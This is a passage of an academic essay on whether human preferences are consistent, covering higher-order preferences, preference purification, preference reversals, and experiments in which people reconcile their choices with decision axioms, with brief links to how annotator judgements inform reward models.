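By either standard, the guest and the mother can be consistent. The shopper probably is not, because he would not defend his purchases by citing a rule about neighbouring balls, and he is ashamed of some of them. Contextual and symbolic complexity therefore mostly explain why people look inconsistent to an observer who has left their values out of the description. The strong evaluator's struggle, however, can produce choices that are inconsistent even on a description the chooser accepts.

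Not every response to context reflects a value, either. *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* (Jian, 2025) draws on experiments in which contrast with a reference point distorts how people judge an option. For example, a flat may look bright to someone who has just viewed a basement. That impression doesn't reflect anything she values, and she would probably revise it if she saw the flat again the next day.

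### Whether animals do better

Stanovich's comparison with animals depends on what "rational" means. Bateson (2010) notes that researchers have applied the word both to the mechanisms behind a choice and to its outcome. The biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three uses in *The tribulations of Rationality in Philosophy, Economics and Biology* (2004). A creature is PP-rational, in the sense used by philosophers and psychologists, if it adopts beliefs for appropriate reasons. It is E-rational, in the economists' sense, if its choices are consistent enough to count as maximising something. It is B-rational, in the biologists' sense, if its behaviour maximises its fitness, roughly the spread of its genes. None of these is rational integration, which requires higher-order preferences.

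Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, uses these distinctions against Stanovich. He reconstructs the argument as follows.

1. Natural selection makes creatures B-rational.
2. Non-human animals, whose minds and surroundings are simple, are easily E-rational as well.
3. Humans, whose minds and surroundings are complex, find it hard to be E-rational.
4. So human complexity breaks a link between fitness and consistency that holds elsewhere in nature.

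Zilhão objects that no such link exists. As Kacelnik observed, a creature that consistently maximises its fitness is E-rational by definition, because it consistently maximises something. But an observer cannot tell from this which of its visible choices will be consistent. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, discuss animals that sometimes visit a poorer source of food to check whether it has improved. Their choices look intransitive, but the habit helps them survive.

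Animals appear to violate the axioms. The biologist Sharoni Shafir reported in 1994 that some honeybees had circular preferences among artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. This counts against a claim that bees are more rational than people. Bateson and two colleagues found in 2002 that hummingbirds' preference between two artificial flowers changed when the researchers added a third.

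Redescription can also make animals' seemingly inconsistent choices consistent. In 2004, Kacelnik and two colleagues showed that adding a poor option could change starlings' choices, but the effect depended on whether the birds' bodily state also differed between the tests. A hungrier starling faces a different problem, so it can choose differently without being inconsistent. Zilhão warns that such explanations become trivial if biologists can always find one, and he thinks this puts humans and other animals in the same position.

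In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a prize, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People tend to refuse low offers as unfair. When Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello adapted the game for chimpanzees in 2007, the proposers almost always made selfish offers and the responders almost always accepted anything above zero, as if they were maximising their own food. This comparison between the species does not test the axioms, which only require that an individual's choices not conflict with each other. A woman who refuses two dollars out of ten because she cares more about fairness may still have transitive preferences that satisfy independence.

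Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no more consistent than humans, but a few violations in each species do not show that the rates are equal. The rates are also hard to compare, because a bee learns about flowers by visiting them repeatedly, while a person in an experiment may answer each question once. Still, Zilhão's objection undermines Stanovich's assumption that simple creatures are naturally consistent and that only human inconsistency needs a special explanation.

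His argument still includes the narrower claim that people choose less consistently when their levels of preference conflict. Psychologists can test this without studying animals or assuming anything about evolution, and Stanovich cites experiments by Leonard Lee, On Amir and Dan Ariely to support it.

### Why the higher preference should win

The shopper could end his struggle by learning to prefer the union-made ball or by ceasing to care who sews footballs. Many people would say he should learn to prefer the union-made ball, because his higher-order preference represents him better than his liking for low prices. But a higher-order preference is also a preference, so if his liking for low prices represents him only when he approves of it, his disapproval of that liking should represent him only when he approves of the disapproval, and so on. If the disapproval needs no further approval,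 it is unclear why the liking needs any.

Frankfurt's first answer was that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire, after which questions about higher levels no longer arise for her. Watson found this arbitrary, since it does not explain why the commitment has an authority that ordinary desires lack. Frankfurt later suggested, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), that a person need only be satisfied with her desires, meaning that she has no urge to change them. This stops the regress, because lacking an urge is not a further desire. However, a person may be satisfied because she is exhausted or has been indoctrinated.

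Stanovich accepts that the hierarchy of preferences has no limit in principle, but he thinks three levels is realistic for most people outside social matters. This practical limit comes from how much people can keep in mind, so it doesn't give the highest preference they reach any special authority.

Taylor could answer that a strong evaluation has authority because of what it is about, so the shopper should listen to his conscience because exploiting children is wrong. But then being higher-order adds nothing to the preference's authority, since a first-order preference for footballs that children did not make would have the same authority. People can also be wrong about what is worthy. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is theft, and he is ashamed of the sympathy that stops him from turning Jim in. If Huck wishes he felt less sympathy, that higher-order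 preference is worse than the sympathy itself.

Neurath's boat, in which no level is privileged, fits Huck's case better than a hierarchy does, because it lets Huck use his sympathy for Jim to criticise his ideas about theft. The harmful higher-order judgements that Stanovich warns of can come from memes, which are ideas that spread between people whether or not they benefit those who hold them. In the interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich still describes genes and memes as having goals that may differ from the person's own.

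The boat analogy does not provide a way to identify which parts of an outlook need revising, though. Big Questions Online describes how revision can go wrong. Markets make common first-order desires cheap and easy to satisfy, and people may then decide that whatever everyone does cannot be so bad. If the shopper talks himself out of his concern for the children in this way, he has used one part of his outlook to revise another, as the analogy permits. A critic who says his preferences have become worse needs a reason to care about the children that does not depend on the shopper still caring about them.

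Even a sound higher-order preference need not determine what a person does now. The smoker's wish to lose his craving gives him a reason to take the pill that removes it. But it gives him no reason to refuse tonight's cigarette while the craving remains, because abstaining with a craving is his worst option. The shopper, by contrast, objects to what his money pays for, so he has a reason to buy the union-made ball tonight even if he never learns to like paying for it.

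### What a motive to be rational can accommodate

Those who believe in a master rationality motive, a desire to act in accordance with reasons, can accept most of this. Someone with that desire still needs reasons to act on, and strong evaluations are an obvious source of them. The motive may even explain why the soldier dreads deserting with no qualms, because he thinks he would still have a reason to stay even if he stopped wanting to. The motive also doesn't require privileging any level of preference, since a person can look for reasons at every level. Stanovich himself believes both in the motive and in the struggle that makes strong evaluators inconsistent.

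They cannot accept that particular values explain everything and that no general desire for reasons lies behind them. They should also be careful about treating a person's contradictions as random departures from the ranking she would endorse. Suppose the annotator who wishes she did not enjoy flattery picks the flattering answer in half of her comparisons and the candid one in the rest. The noisy-rational model would give both kinds of answer the same score, as if she were indifferent between them. But she thinks candour is better, and if she resolved her struggle in its favour, she would pick the candid answer every time.

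## The case that there is no consistent chooser beneath the choices

The annotator who wavers between flattery and candour has at least decided which is better. Other people give contradictory answers when the same question is put in different forms, and nothing they value favours either answer. Economists often assume that such people have consistent preferences but make errors in expressing them. The noisy-rational model of annotators rests on a similar assumption. If people have no consistent preferences, it is unclear what the errors depart from.

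### Purifying preferences

Economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, which is difficult when people's preferences depend on how they are asked. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Other students were given the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Every student would go home with either a mug or some money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but knowing this doesn't tell us which of the two valuations is wrong.

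Many behavioural economists respond with preference purification, which means correcting observed choices for error in order to recover the real preferences a person is supposed to have. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. On this view, a person's real preferences are the ones she would act on if she had all of these.

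Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues turned the idea into a statistical procedure. They imagined a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's earlier answers to questions about gambles with his health. The answers contradict each other. The doctor fits them with a psychological model that allows for two biases, distorting probabilities and weighing losses more heavily than gains. She then removes both biases from the model and acts on the preferences that remain.

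In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that purification treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The agent reasons perfectly and has consistent preferences, but hunger, inattention and weakness of will distort them before the person acts on them. The inner agent stands for an assumed capacity to form consistent preferences through error-free reasoning, and no economist believes that people literally contain one. They object that nobody has shown that people have this capacity. A psychologist can explain why shoppers buy whatever is on prominent display by describing how the display draws their attention. Calling one distribution of attention correct and the others errors adds nothing to the explanation.

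Slow, deliberate reasoning, or Type 2 processing, is a doubtful candidate for the inner agent. It evolved later than automatic processes, as an addition to them. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect it to work on its own, or to produce consistent preferences if it did.

### Cake at the front, fruit at the front

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is easiest to see. Suppose a customer called Joe behaves like this:

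cake at the front, fruit behind: he takes the cake

fruit at the front, cake behind: he takes the fruit

Joe would pay slightly more for whichever item is in front, cake or fruit, though he doesn't think their position matters. The axioms of rational choice assume that he has a single ranking of them, but he seems to have two, depending on which is in front. A manager who wants to give Joe what he really prefers needs to know which of his choices is the mistake.

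One of Joe's choices could be an error if he were ignorant of something relevant, but he knows what cake and fruit taste like and what they do to him. To rule out subtler ignorance, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, knowledge of every published fact and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner can work out exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth, and no known calculation derives the answer from the facts. If his reasons don't settle the question, he violates no principle of reasoning by taking whichever item catches his eye.

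We can't identify the error by appealing to weakness of will either. Self-control helps a person do what he judges best, and Joe hasn't judged either option best.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman suggests looking at regret. If Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, it seems obvious that he really prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but if he reached the counter and found he had too little money for the cake, he might regret having to eat the cheaper fruit. Asking him which situation brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when asked.

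Even Hausman, who thinks that the logic of "better than" requires transitivity, does not insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. If SuperReasoner accepted that requirement, he would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit. He could consistently prefer either one, but it would not be a preference that Joe had all along.

This argument shows only that Joe's choices could depend on the counter without either being an error, so economists who want to call one an error need evidence about Joe. It leaves open that people sometimes have settled preferences. If Joe regretted the cake everywhere, including at the counter with the cake in front of him, that would be good evidence that he preferred fruit.

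Joe is also unlike the dinner guest, who leaves the last apple because of a firm preference for good manners. Joe's choices depend on something he considers irrelevant, and he may have no firm preference that a better description could reveal.

### When prices contradict choices

Joe is imaginary, but psychologists have found similar behaviour in real people. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

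P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1

$ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who would rather play the P bet should ask at least as much for it as for the $ bet. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

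Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random error could explain the results. They let p be the probability that a student truly preferred the P bet and allowed separate error rates for choosing and pricing. To fit the data, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, which is impossible because its maximum is 0.25. At that maximum, where p is ½, reversals in the two directions should be equally common. But students chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher 42.5% of the time, and did the opposite only 3.1% of the time.

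A better explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To set a price, they start with the amount they could win, such as $16, and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. To choose between bets, they pay more attention to the odds. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes a later test of this idea. When the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which are harder to convert into a price, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

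Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the wording and context of the question shape those preferences. He quotes an old story about three baseball umpires judging whether each pitch is good. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Preference purification assumes that people are like the first umpire, with real preferences that they report imperfectly. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire best.

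Lichtenstein interviewed one student at length about a similar pair of bets, played for points. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, he chose the safer bet all three times, but finally priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. She then took him through a money pump in which he would buy the riskier bet from her for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, and sell that back to her for 401, leaving him with neither bet and 149 fewer points. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent but could not say which one was wrong. He said that lowering the 550 to 399 would make him look rational, but he would not really sell the bet for 399. He also said he would not be happier playing the riskier bet.

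In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals, using stronger incentives and other controls, but they still found many. Later researchers did eliminate reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. These traders may have discovered what they had preferred all along, or they may have constructed a consistent preference because inconsistency was expensive. Researchers could test this by training the same people in different markets and seeing whether they arrived at the same ranking.

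The claim that people have no preferences until they choose is probably exaggerated. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to baseline within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon interprets this as evidence that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, but preferences can only return to a baseline that already existed. People may have stable leanings that are too vague to settle a close choice.

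### Correcting only false beliefs and slips

Some economists attempt a less ambitious purification. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer a person's beliefs about the odds from his bets. If his beliefs are wrong, they work out what he would have chosen had he known the true odds. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose discarding choices made when people could not properly take in or process the information. They then rely on the preferences that stay the same across the remaining situations and accept that the others are ambiguous.

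Infante and colleagues accept some corrections of this kind. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product on complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Calling this an error is reasonable because customers would rather pay less for the same thing. Tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no similar way to rank cake against fruit.

If Joe thought the cake was sugar-free or had not seen the fruit, a manager would help him get what he wanted by telling him the facts. But if he knows what both are, has looked at both, and finds the one in front more tempting, the manager cannot correct this without knowing how tempting a cake ought to look.

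The student with the two bets is a harder case. He explained his price of 550 for the riskier bet by saying that he had roughly a one-in-three chance of winning 1,600 points, and 550 was about a third of that. He left out the two-in-three chance of losing 150 points. With the loss included, the bet is worth about 385 points on average, almost exactly as much as the safer bet, so his price may have been a mistake. But he is free to value a bet at more than its average, and when Lichtenstein suggested a lower price, he said it would not be right for him.

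This modest kind of purification avoids most of the criticism, but only by dropping the claim that everyone has consistent underlying preferences. Correcting Joe's beliefs about the cake can still leave him with two rankings.

### The Econ above

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2022), the philosopher Lukas Beck defends a more ambitious kind of purification without an inner agent. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational people of economic theory.) Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which requires a person to form her attitudes by the right process, from structural rationality, which requires only that her attitudes fit together. She could become structurally rational, for example, because a friend pointed out her contradictions. Beck defines her purified preferences as those she would have if she were structurally rational but otherwise as similar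 as possible to her actual self. This definition does not require anything in her mind to have already produced those preferences.

Beck applies this to Hausman's example of someone who regrets eating cake. She intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is up to her, but she intends to choose the cake. If she intended to choose the fruit instead, her attitudes would fit together, so her intention to choose the cake looks like the error. However, they would also fit together if she stopped intending to stay healthy, which is just as small a change.

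Beck suggests breaking such ties with common knowledge about what is good for people, for example that health usually is. This is reasonable for estimating her welfare, which is Beck's aim, but it doesn't reveal what she prefers. Beck also suggests, more promisingly, that giving up on health would make her inconsistent elsewhere, for example if she also gets up early to go running. That would be evidence about her, but it would not help with Joe if he wants both health and small pleasures and doesn't think health requires fruit at every lunch.

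The same difficulty affects people who sincerely accept the axioms. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on them, and then violated it when he considered two choices devised by Maurice Allais:

1. $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
2. an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000

Savage at first preferred the certain $500,000 in choice 1 and the chance of $2,500,000 in choice 2, a combination that independence rules out. Each choice can be treated as a lottery with 100 tickets. Whichever option he picks, 89 of the tickets pay $500,000 in choice 1 and nothing in choice 2. The options differ only in the other eleven tickets, which in both choices give him either $500,000 for certain or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage asked himself which he would rather have and preferred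 the certain money. He therefore reversed his preference in choice 2 and said that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues respond that Savage had merely consulted another inclination and trusted it more than the others. Someone else could accept the same axiom, feel surer about choice 2, and reverse choice 1 instead. The axiom implies that Savage had to change one of his preferences, but it doesn't determine which one was the error.

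### Whose standard it is

An economist who holds people to a standard of consistency they don't accept is adjusting the data to fit her model, not correcting their errors. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and they don't object to it as long as she is open about it. An economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one address to a worker with two homes, but she doesn't claim that he secretly lives in only one. Developers could similarly treat a reward function as a convenient summary of an annotator's judgements, but they could not then say that an annotator who contradicts herself has erred by her own standard.

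Beck wants to say that people's inconsistent preferences are mistaken by their own standards, which presupposes that they endorse the requirements of structural rationality. The claim therefore depends on people's higher-order preferences. If Joe endorses consistency as a standard for his own preferences, he would rather have one ranking of cake and fruit than two, so he has a reason of his own to object to the counter's influence, even if he has no settled preference between cake and fruit. If he doesn't care whether his preferences are consistent, his inconsistency violates only a standard that other people hold.

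Whether people endorse this standard is an empirical question, and Beck assumes an answer to it. A person might agree with an axiom in the abstract but reject it once she saw which of her choices it ruled out. Her endorsement could also depend on context, just as Joe might value consistency when filling in a questionnaire and spontaneity when hungry.

Lichtenstein and Slovic collected some early evidence when they had 14 students play for real money and interviewed eleven who had reversed their preferences. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. The interviewer pressed harder when students resisted, so some may have changed their answers to end the conversation. Better evidence would come from asking people whether they accept an axiom before showing them that they have violated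 it, then letting them give up either the axiom or their choices.

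## Whether people regard their violations of the axioms as mistakes

Economists have tested whether people hold themselves to the axioms of rational choice by showing them their own violations and asking what they want to change. In an influential experiment from 2022, people who resolved the conflict between an axiom and their choices usually kept the axiom and changed the choices. But in a similar experiment reported in 2026, people stood by most of the violations that the researchers could clearly classify. If the 2022 result is typical, an annotator who contradicts herself has often erred by her own standard, as the defence of the noisy-rational model requires, but if the 2026 result is typical, she would often stand by the contradiction.

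### Savage's correction and Gilboa's test

The idea behind these experiments goes back to Savage, who at first preferred the certain $500,000 in Allais's first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second, and then reversed the second preference. Let u be the utility he assigns to each prize, with u($0) = 0. If he ranks gambles by expected utility, his two original preferences require:

u($500,000) > 0.10·u($2,500,000) + 0.89·u($500,000)

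0.10·u($2,500,000) > 0.11·u($500,000)

Subtracting 0.89·u($500,000) from both sides of the upper line leaves 0.11·u($500,000) > 0.10·u($2,500,000), which contradicts the lower line. So no utilities fit both preferences. This holds however cautious a person is about risk, because expected utility theory expresses that caution in the utilities.

The preferences are still easy to sympathise with. In both choices, the riskier option adds one percentage point to the chance of winning nothing. In the first, that chance rises from 0% to 1%, so winning is no longer certain. In the second, it rises from 89% to 90%, which many people would barely notice. Someone who thinks certainty is valuable in itself has a reason for both preferences.

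Savage nevertheless decided that he had made an error. He admitted in 1954 that preferences are subjective and so cannot be wrong in one important sense, but he thought that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) turn this idea into a definition in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, where a mistake is a violation of an axiom that the chooser would not maintain after understanding the full implications of the axiom and of her choices. On this definition, Savage's second preference was a mistake because he gave it up, but someone who followed the same argument and kept both preferences would not have made one.

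In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa urged researchers to ask the people whose choices they study whether they regard their violations of the axioms as mistakes. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under his proposal, people who revise their choices after learning about an axiom show that they considered their behaviour irrational, and teaching may then rescue the classical theory. People who persist consider their violations rational, and the theory may be the wrong standard for them. The test is subjective, so the same pair of choices can be rational for one person and irrational for another.

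Gilboa's test gives more weight to a person's second answer than to her first. Nielsen and Rehbeck defend this by arguing that she has strictly more information the second time, since she can see the axiom and her choices side by side. But she also gives her second answer in a new context, in front of an experimenter who has just pointed out a conflict. Anyone who doubts that Joe's choice at the cafeteria counter reveals what he really wants could also doubt that his answers in a laboratory do.

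### Arguing with the chooser

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran the first experiment of this kind in 1968. He gave people choices that tended to make them violate several axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) say this early work gives evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. They also list its weaknesses, including small samples, weak or absent incentives, and conversations that the experimenter could steer. A participant may change his choices out of embarrassment when an expert on decisions tells him they break a rule.

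In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices like those of Allais and Ellsberg, then showed them arguments for and against the choices they had made. The argument for Savage's position was that 89 of the 100 tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes, so she should ignore them. This is his "sure-thing principle", which is closely related to the independence axiom. The argument for Allais's position was that it is foolish to gamble with a certain fortune, but someone who will probably win nothing anyway may as well try for the bigger prize. Few participants revised their choices, even after reading an explicit explanation of how they had violated the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as a sign that pressure from the experimenter may not matter much in such studies.

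Twenty-nine people making imaginary choices are weak evidence, but Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with real payments and a much larger sample, and published further evidence in 2025. Their participants also tended to keep the choices that violated the axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues report in a working paper, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2024, revised 2026), that choices in the replication violated the sure-thing principle systematically after participants had read the arguments for and against it, but not before.

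These experiments test an axiom only as it applies to particular gambles. A participant who keeps Allais's choices may reject the sure-thing principle altogether, or may accept it as a general rule but want an exception when a fortune is at stake. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked people to rate general rules from zero to ten, but did not ask them to compare those ratings with their choices.

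### Rules that choose on a person's behalf

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about the rules first. They offered 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, a series of rules that could make choices for them. Three of the rules were transitivity, independence and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The other three were:

- First-order stochastic dominance: if one gamble gives at least as good a chance as another of winning more than any given amount, choose it.
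- Branch independence: if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome in both gambles should not change the choice between them.
- Consistency: someone who chooses one gamble over another should make the same choice again.

The preferences in Allais's example violate branch independence directly, since the second pair of options is the same as the first except that an 89% chance of nothing replaces an 89% chance of $500,000 in both options.

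Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes between $0 and $30. They had to look at it for at least 30 seconds before deciding whether to accept the rule, and their decision could affect their earnings. For example, if the decision about independence of irrelevant alternatives was randomly selected to count for payment, the participant would first choose her favourite of three gambles. The next choice would be between that favourite and one of the other two. If she had accepted the rule, her favourite would be selected automatically. If she had refused it, she would make this choice herself.

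Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered by pairing each real axiom with a "control" axiom that prescribed the opposite. The control for transitivity chose C over A for anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C. They also mixed in six meaningless rules to make the pairs harder for participants to notice.

Participants next made 33 choices among gambles, mostly taken from earlier experiments in which many people had violated the axioms. In the reconciliation stage, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. The screen explained why the choices violated the rule and what they would have chosen by following it. They could then drop the rule, change the choices, do both, or change neither.

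Accepting a rule in this experiment is close to expressing a higher-order preference, because the participant says how her preferences should fit together before she knows which gambles she will face. But she is also agreeing to let the rule determine her choices. Someone who believes in transitivity might reject the rule because she likes making her own choices, and someone who thinks a rule is usually right might accept it to save effort.

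Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each of the real axioms, and between 5% and 15% accepted each control rule. Three in five accepted all six axioms, and about two-thirds accepted no control rules. Few participants therefore accepted rules merely to please the experimenter or to avoid thinking.

Accepting an axiom did not make people any more likely to obey it. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it at 30% of their opportunities, and those who had refused it violated it at 24%, a difference small enough to be chance. The gambles were chosen to induce violations, so these rates are a poor guide to how often people violate the axioms in ordinary life. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that people who want to be consistent make more consistent choices.

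Participants' responses to their conflicts varied greatly between axioms. In the table, a conflict is one violation of a rule the participant had accepted. The few remaining conflicts ended in some other combination of changes.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
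| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six controls | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Across the six axioms, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 218 of the 468 conflicts and dropped the axiom in 59. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that when people resolve a conflict, they usually regard the choice as the mistake. When participants resolved conflicts with the control rules, they dropped the rule more often than they changed their choices.

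People left more than a third of their conflicts with the axioms unresolved. Some of them were probably tired. Participants left 31% of their first conflicts unresolved and 40% of their last, which could be chance. But in another version of the experiment, where refusing a rule cost a dollar and people therefore faced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% of first conflicts to 65% of last ones. Gilboa and two colleagues suggest another explanation, that a person can believe in a rule and make an exception to it without giving up either. A man who believes in keeping promises may break one to take a neighbour to hospital, and he would not want to drop the rule or undo the exception.

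### When people obey the opposite rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested the independence axiom on 500 people online. Three-quarters accepted it and one-quarter accepted its opposite. But in the reconciliation stage, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of 471 conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31% of 216. They dropped the axiom in 24% of conflicts and its opposite in 22%. If people change their choices to fit a rule and its opposite equally often, the changes they make to fit the axiom are poor evidence that they think it correct.

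The participants also answered ten questions in the style of the cognitive reflection test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. When people violated independence after accepting it, those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%, while those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the axiom in 30%. The understanding/acceptance principle predicts the reverse, because more reflective people should understand the axiom better and so be more willing to follow it. However, people who understood the instructions better were more likely to accept the axiom in the first place, which fits the principle.

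People who changed their choices to fit independence also made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for people who dropped the axiom. This may mean that they felt strongly about the axiom, or that they had no strong feelings about the gambles and were glad of a rule that would decide for them. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose" and changed all of them to follow the rule. If many people did the same, reconciliation sometimes gave them a preference they had not had before, much as Slovic's third umpire makes a pitch a strike by calling it one.

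Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They pointed out that the overall figure of 47% gives the most weight to axioms with the most questions and people with the most conflicts. Stochastic dominance alone accounted for 194 of the 468. So for each person and axiom, they calculated the share of violations that the person had corrected by changing choices, and compared it with the same share for the controls. There was still an overall difference between axioms and controls, but only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives showed a clear difference when each axiom was taken separately.

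They infer that people do not see their violations of the other four axioms as mistakes, but the strength of the evidence varies by axiom. It is fairly good for independence, where the online experiment was large and found no difference. It is poor for consistency. People corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, a higher share than for any other axiom, but so few had accepted its opposite that there were only seven control conflicts to compare them with. Branch independence had only eight control conflicts, and the original method of analysis does find a difference for it.

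Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on 451 Americans online, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. This time 78% accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. People who had accepted and violated the axiom changed their choices to correct 21% of the violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is statistically clear and confirms the direction of the earlier result. But the laboratory participants had corrected 71% by the same measure, whereas most violations in the new sample went uncorrected, even among people who had accepted the axiom.

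The reanalysis gives two possible explanations for the differences between axioms. People may reject independence, as the Allais experiments suggest, or they may be unable to see that they have violated it. Independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance all involved mixtures of gambles in this experiment, which are hard to think about, whereas transitivity requires only comparing three options. If people don't understand how their choices violate an axiom, keeping those choices doesn't mean they have rejected it.

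The high rate of correction for transitivity may reflect the ease of the questions more than the appeal of the axiom. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of the three sets of gambles that tested transitivity, one option was plainly better than the others, with a higher average prize and less risk of a bad result. Anyone whose choices among those gambles formed a cycle had probably made a mistake, and would recognise it on seeing it.

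### Breaking independence into easier steps

If people keep violating independence because it is hard to understand, they should correct themselves more often when someone divides it into simpler parts. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, divided it into six. One concerns gambles whose prizes are themselves gambles. Under this axiom, a 50% chance of a ticket that has a 50% chance of winning is the same as a single ticket with a 25% chance. The researchers used only probabilities of 50% and 25%, and gave participants some basic training in probability.

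They asked 596 students at Cornell University to choose between hypothetical retirement investments, and presented the same choice in several forms. When a student chose differently in two forms that the axioms treat as equivalent, the screen showed both answers. The student had to say whether it made sense to make the same choice in both questions or different ones, and could then change either answer, both or neither. The students never saw an axiom stated as a general rule.

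The researchers invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later to repeat the procedure, and 237 came. These students revised their original answers 46% of the time when the answers were inconsistent, but only 1.9% of the time when the researchers asked them to reconsider consistent answers, so they were not simply changing answers because someone had asked. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and circular preferences from 38.1% to 5.3%.

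Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a model in which each student has a fixed attitude to risk and answers with random error. The variance of the error fell by 70% between the first answers and the last, and they found no sign that the students had become more or less cautious on average. This is what one would expect if people had stable preferences and expressed them imperfectly. But the model assumes that students' true preferences satisfy expected utility theory, so these results cannot show that they do.

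The study has two important weaknesses. The students had no money at stake, and asking them whether it "makes sense" to answer differently hints that it may not. Comparing these revisions with revisions of consistent answers does not remove the second problem, because students whose answers already match have no reason to take the question as criticism. Benjamin and colleagues accept that explaining violations to people will always put some pressure on them.

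The exception was the axiom "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", which concerns whether people judge an outcome by comparing it with what might have happened instead. Students violated it as often at the end as at the beginning. If they had been changing their other answers only to satisfy the experimenter, they should have changed these too. They seem to have still cared about what might have happened, even after several opportunities to reconsider.

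### Avoiding regret

A person who dreads comparing what she got with what she might have had may violate an axiom on purpose. Herweg and colleagues give an example from their own experiment. A computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the number determines what each gamble pays:

| | 18% of numbers | 20% of numbers | 42% of numbers | 20% of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
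| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

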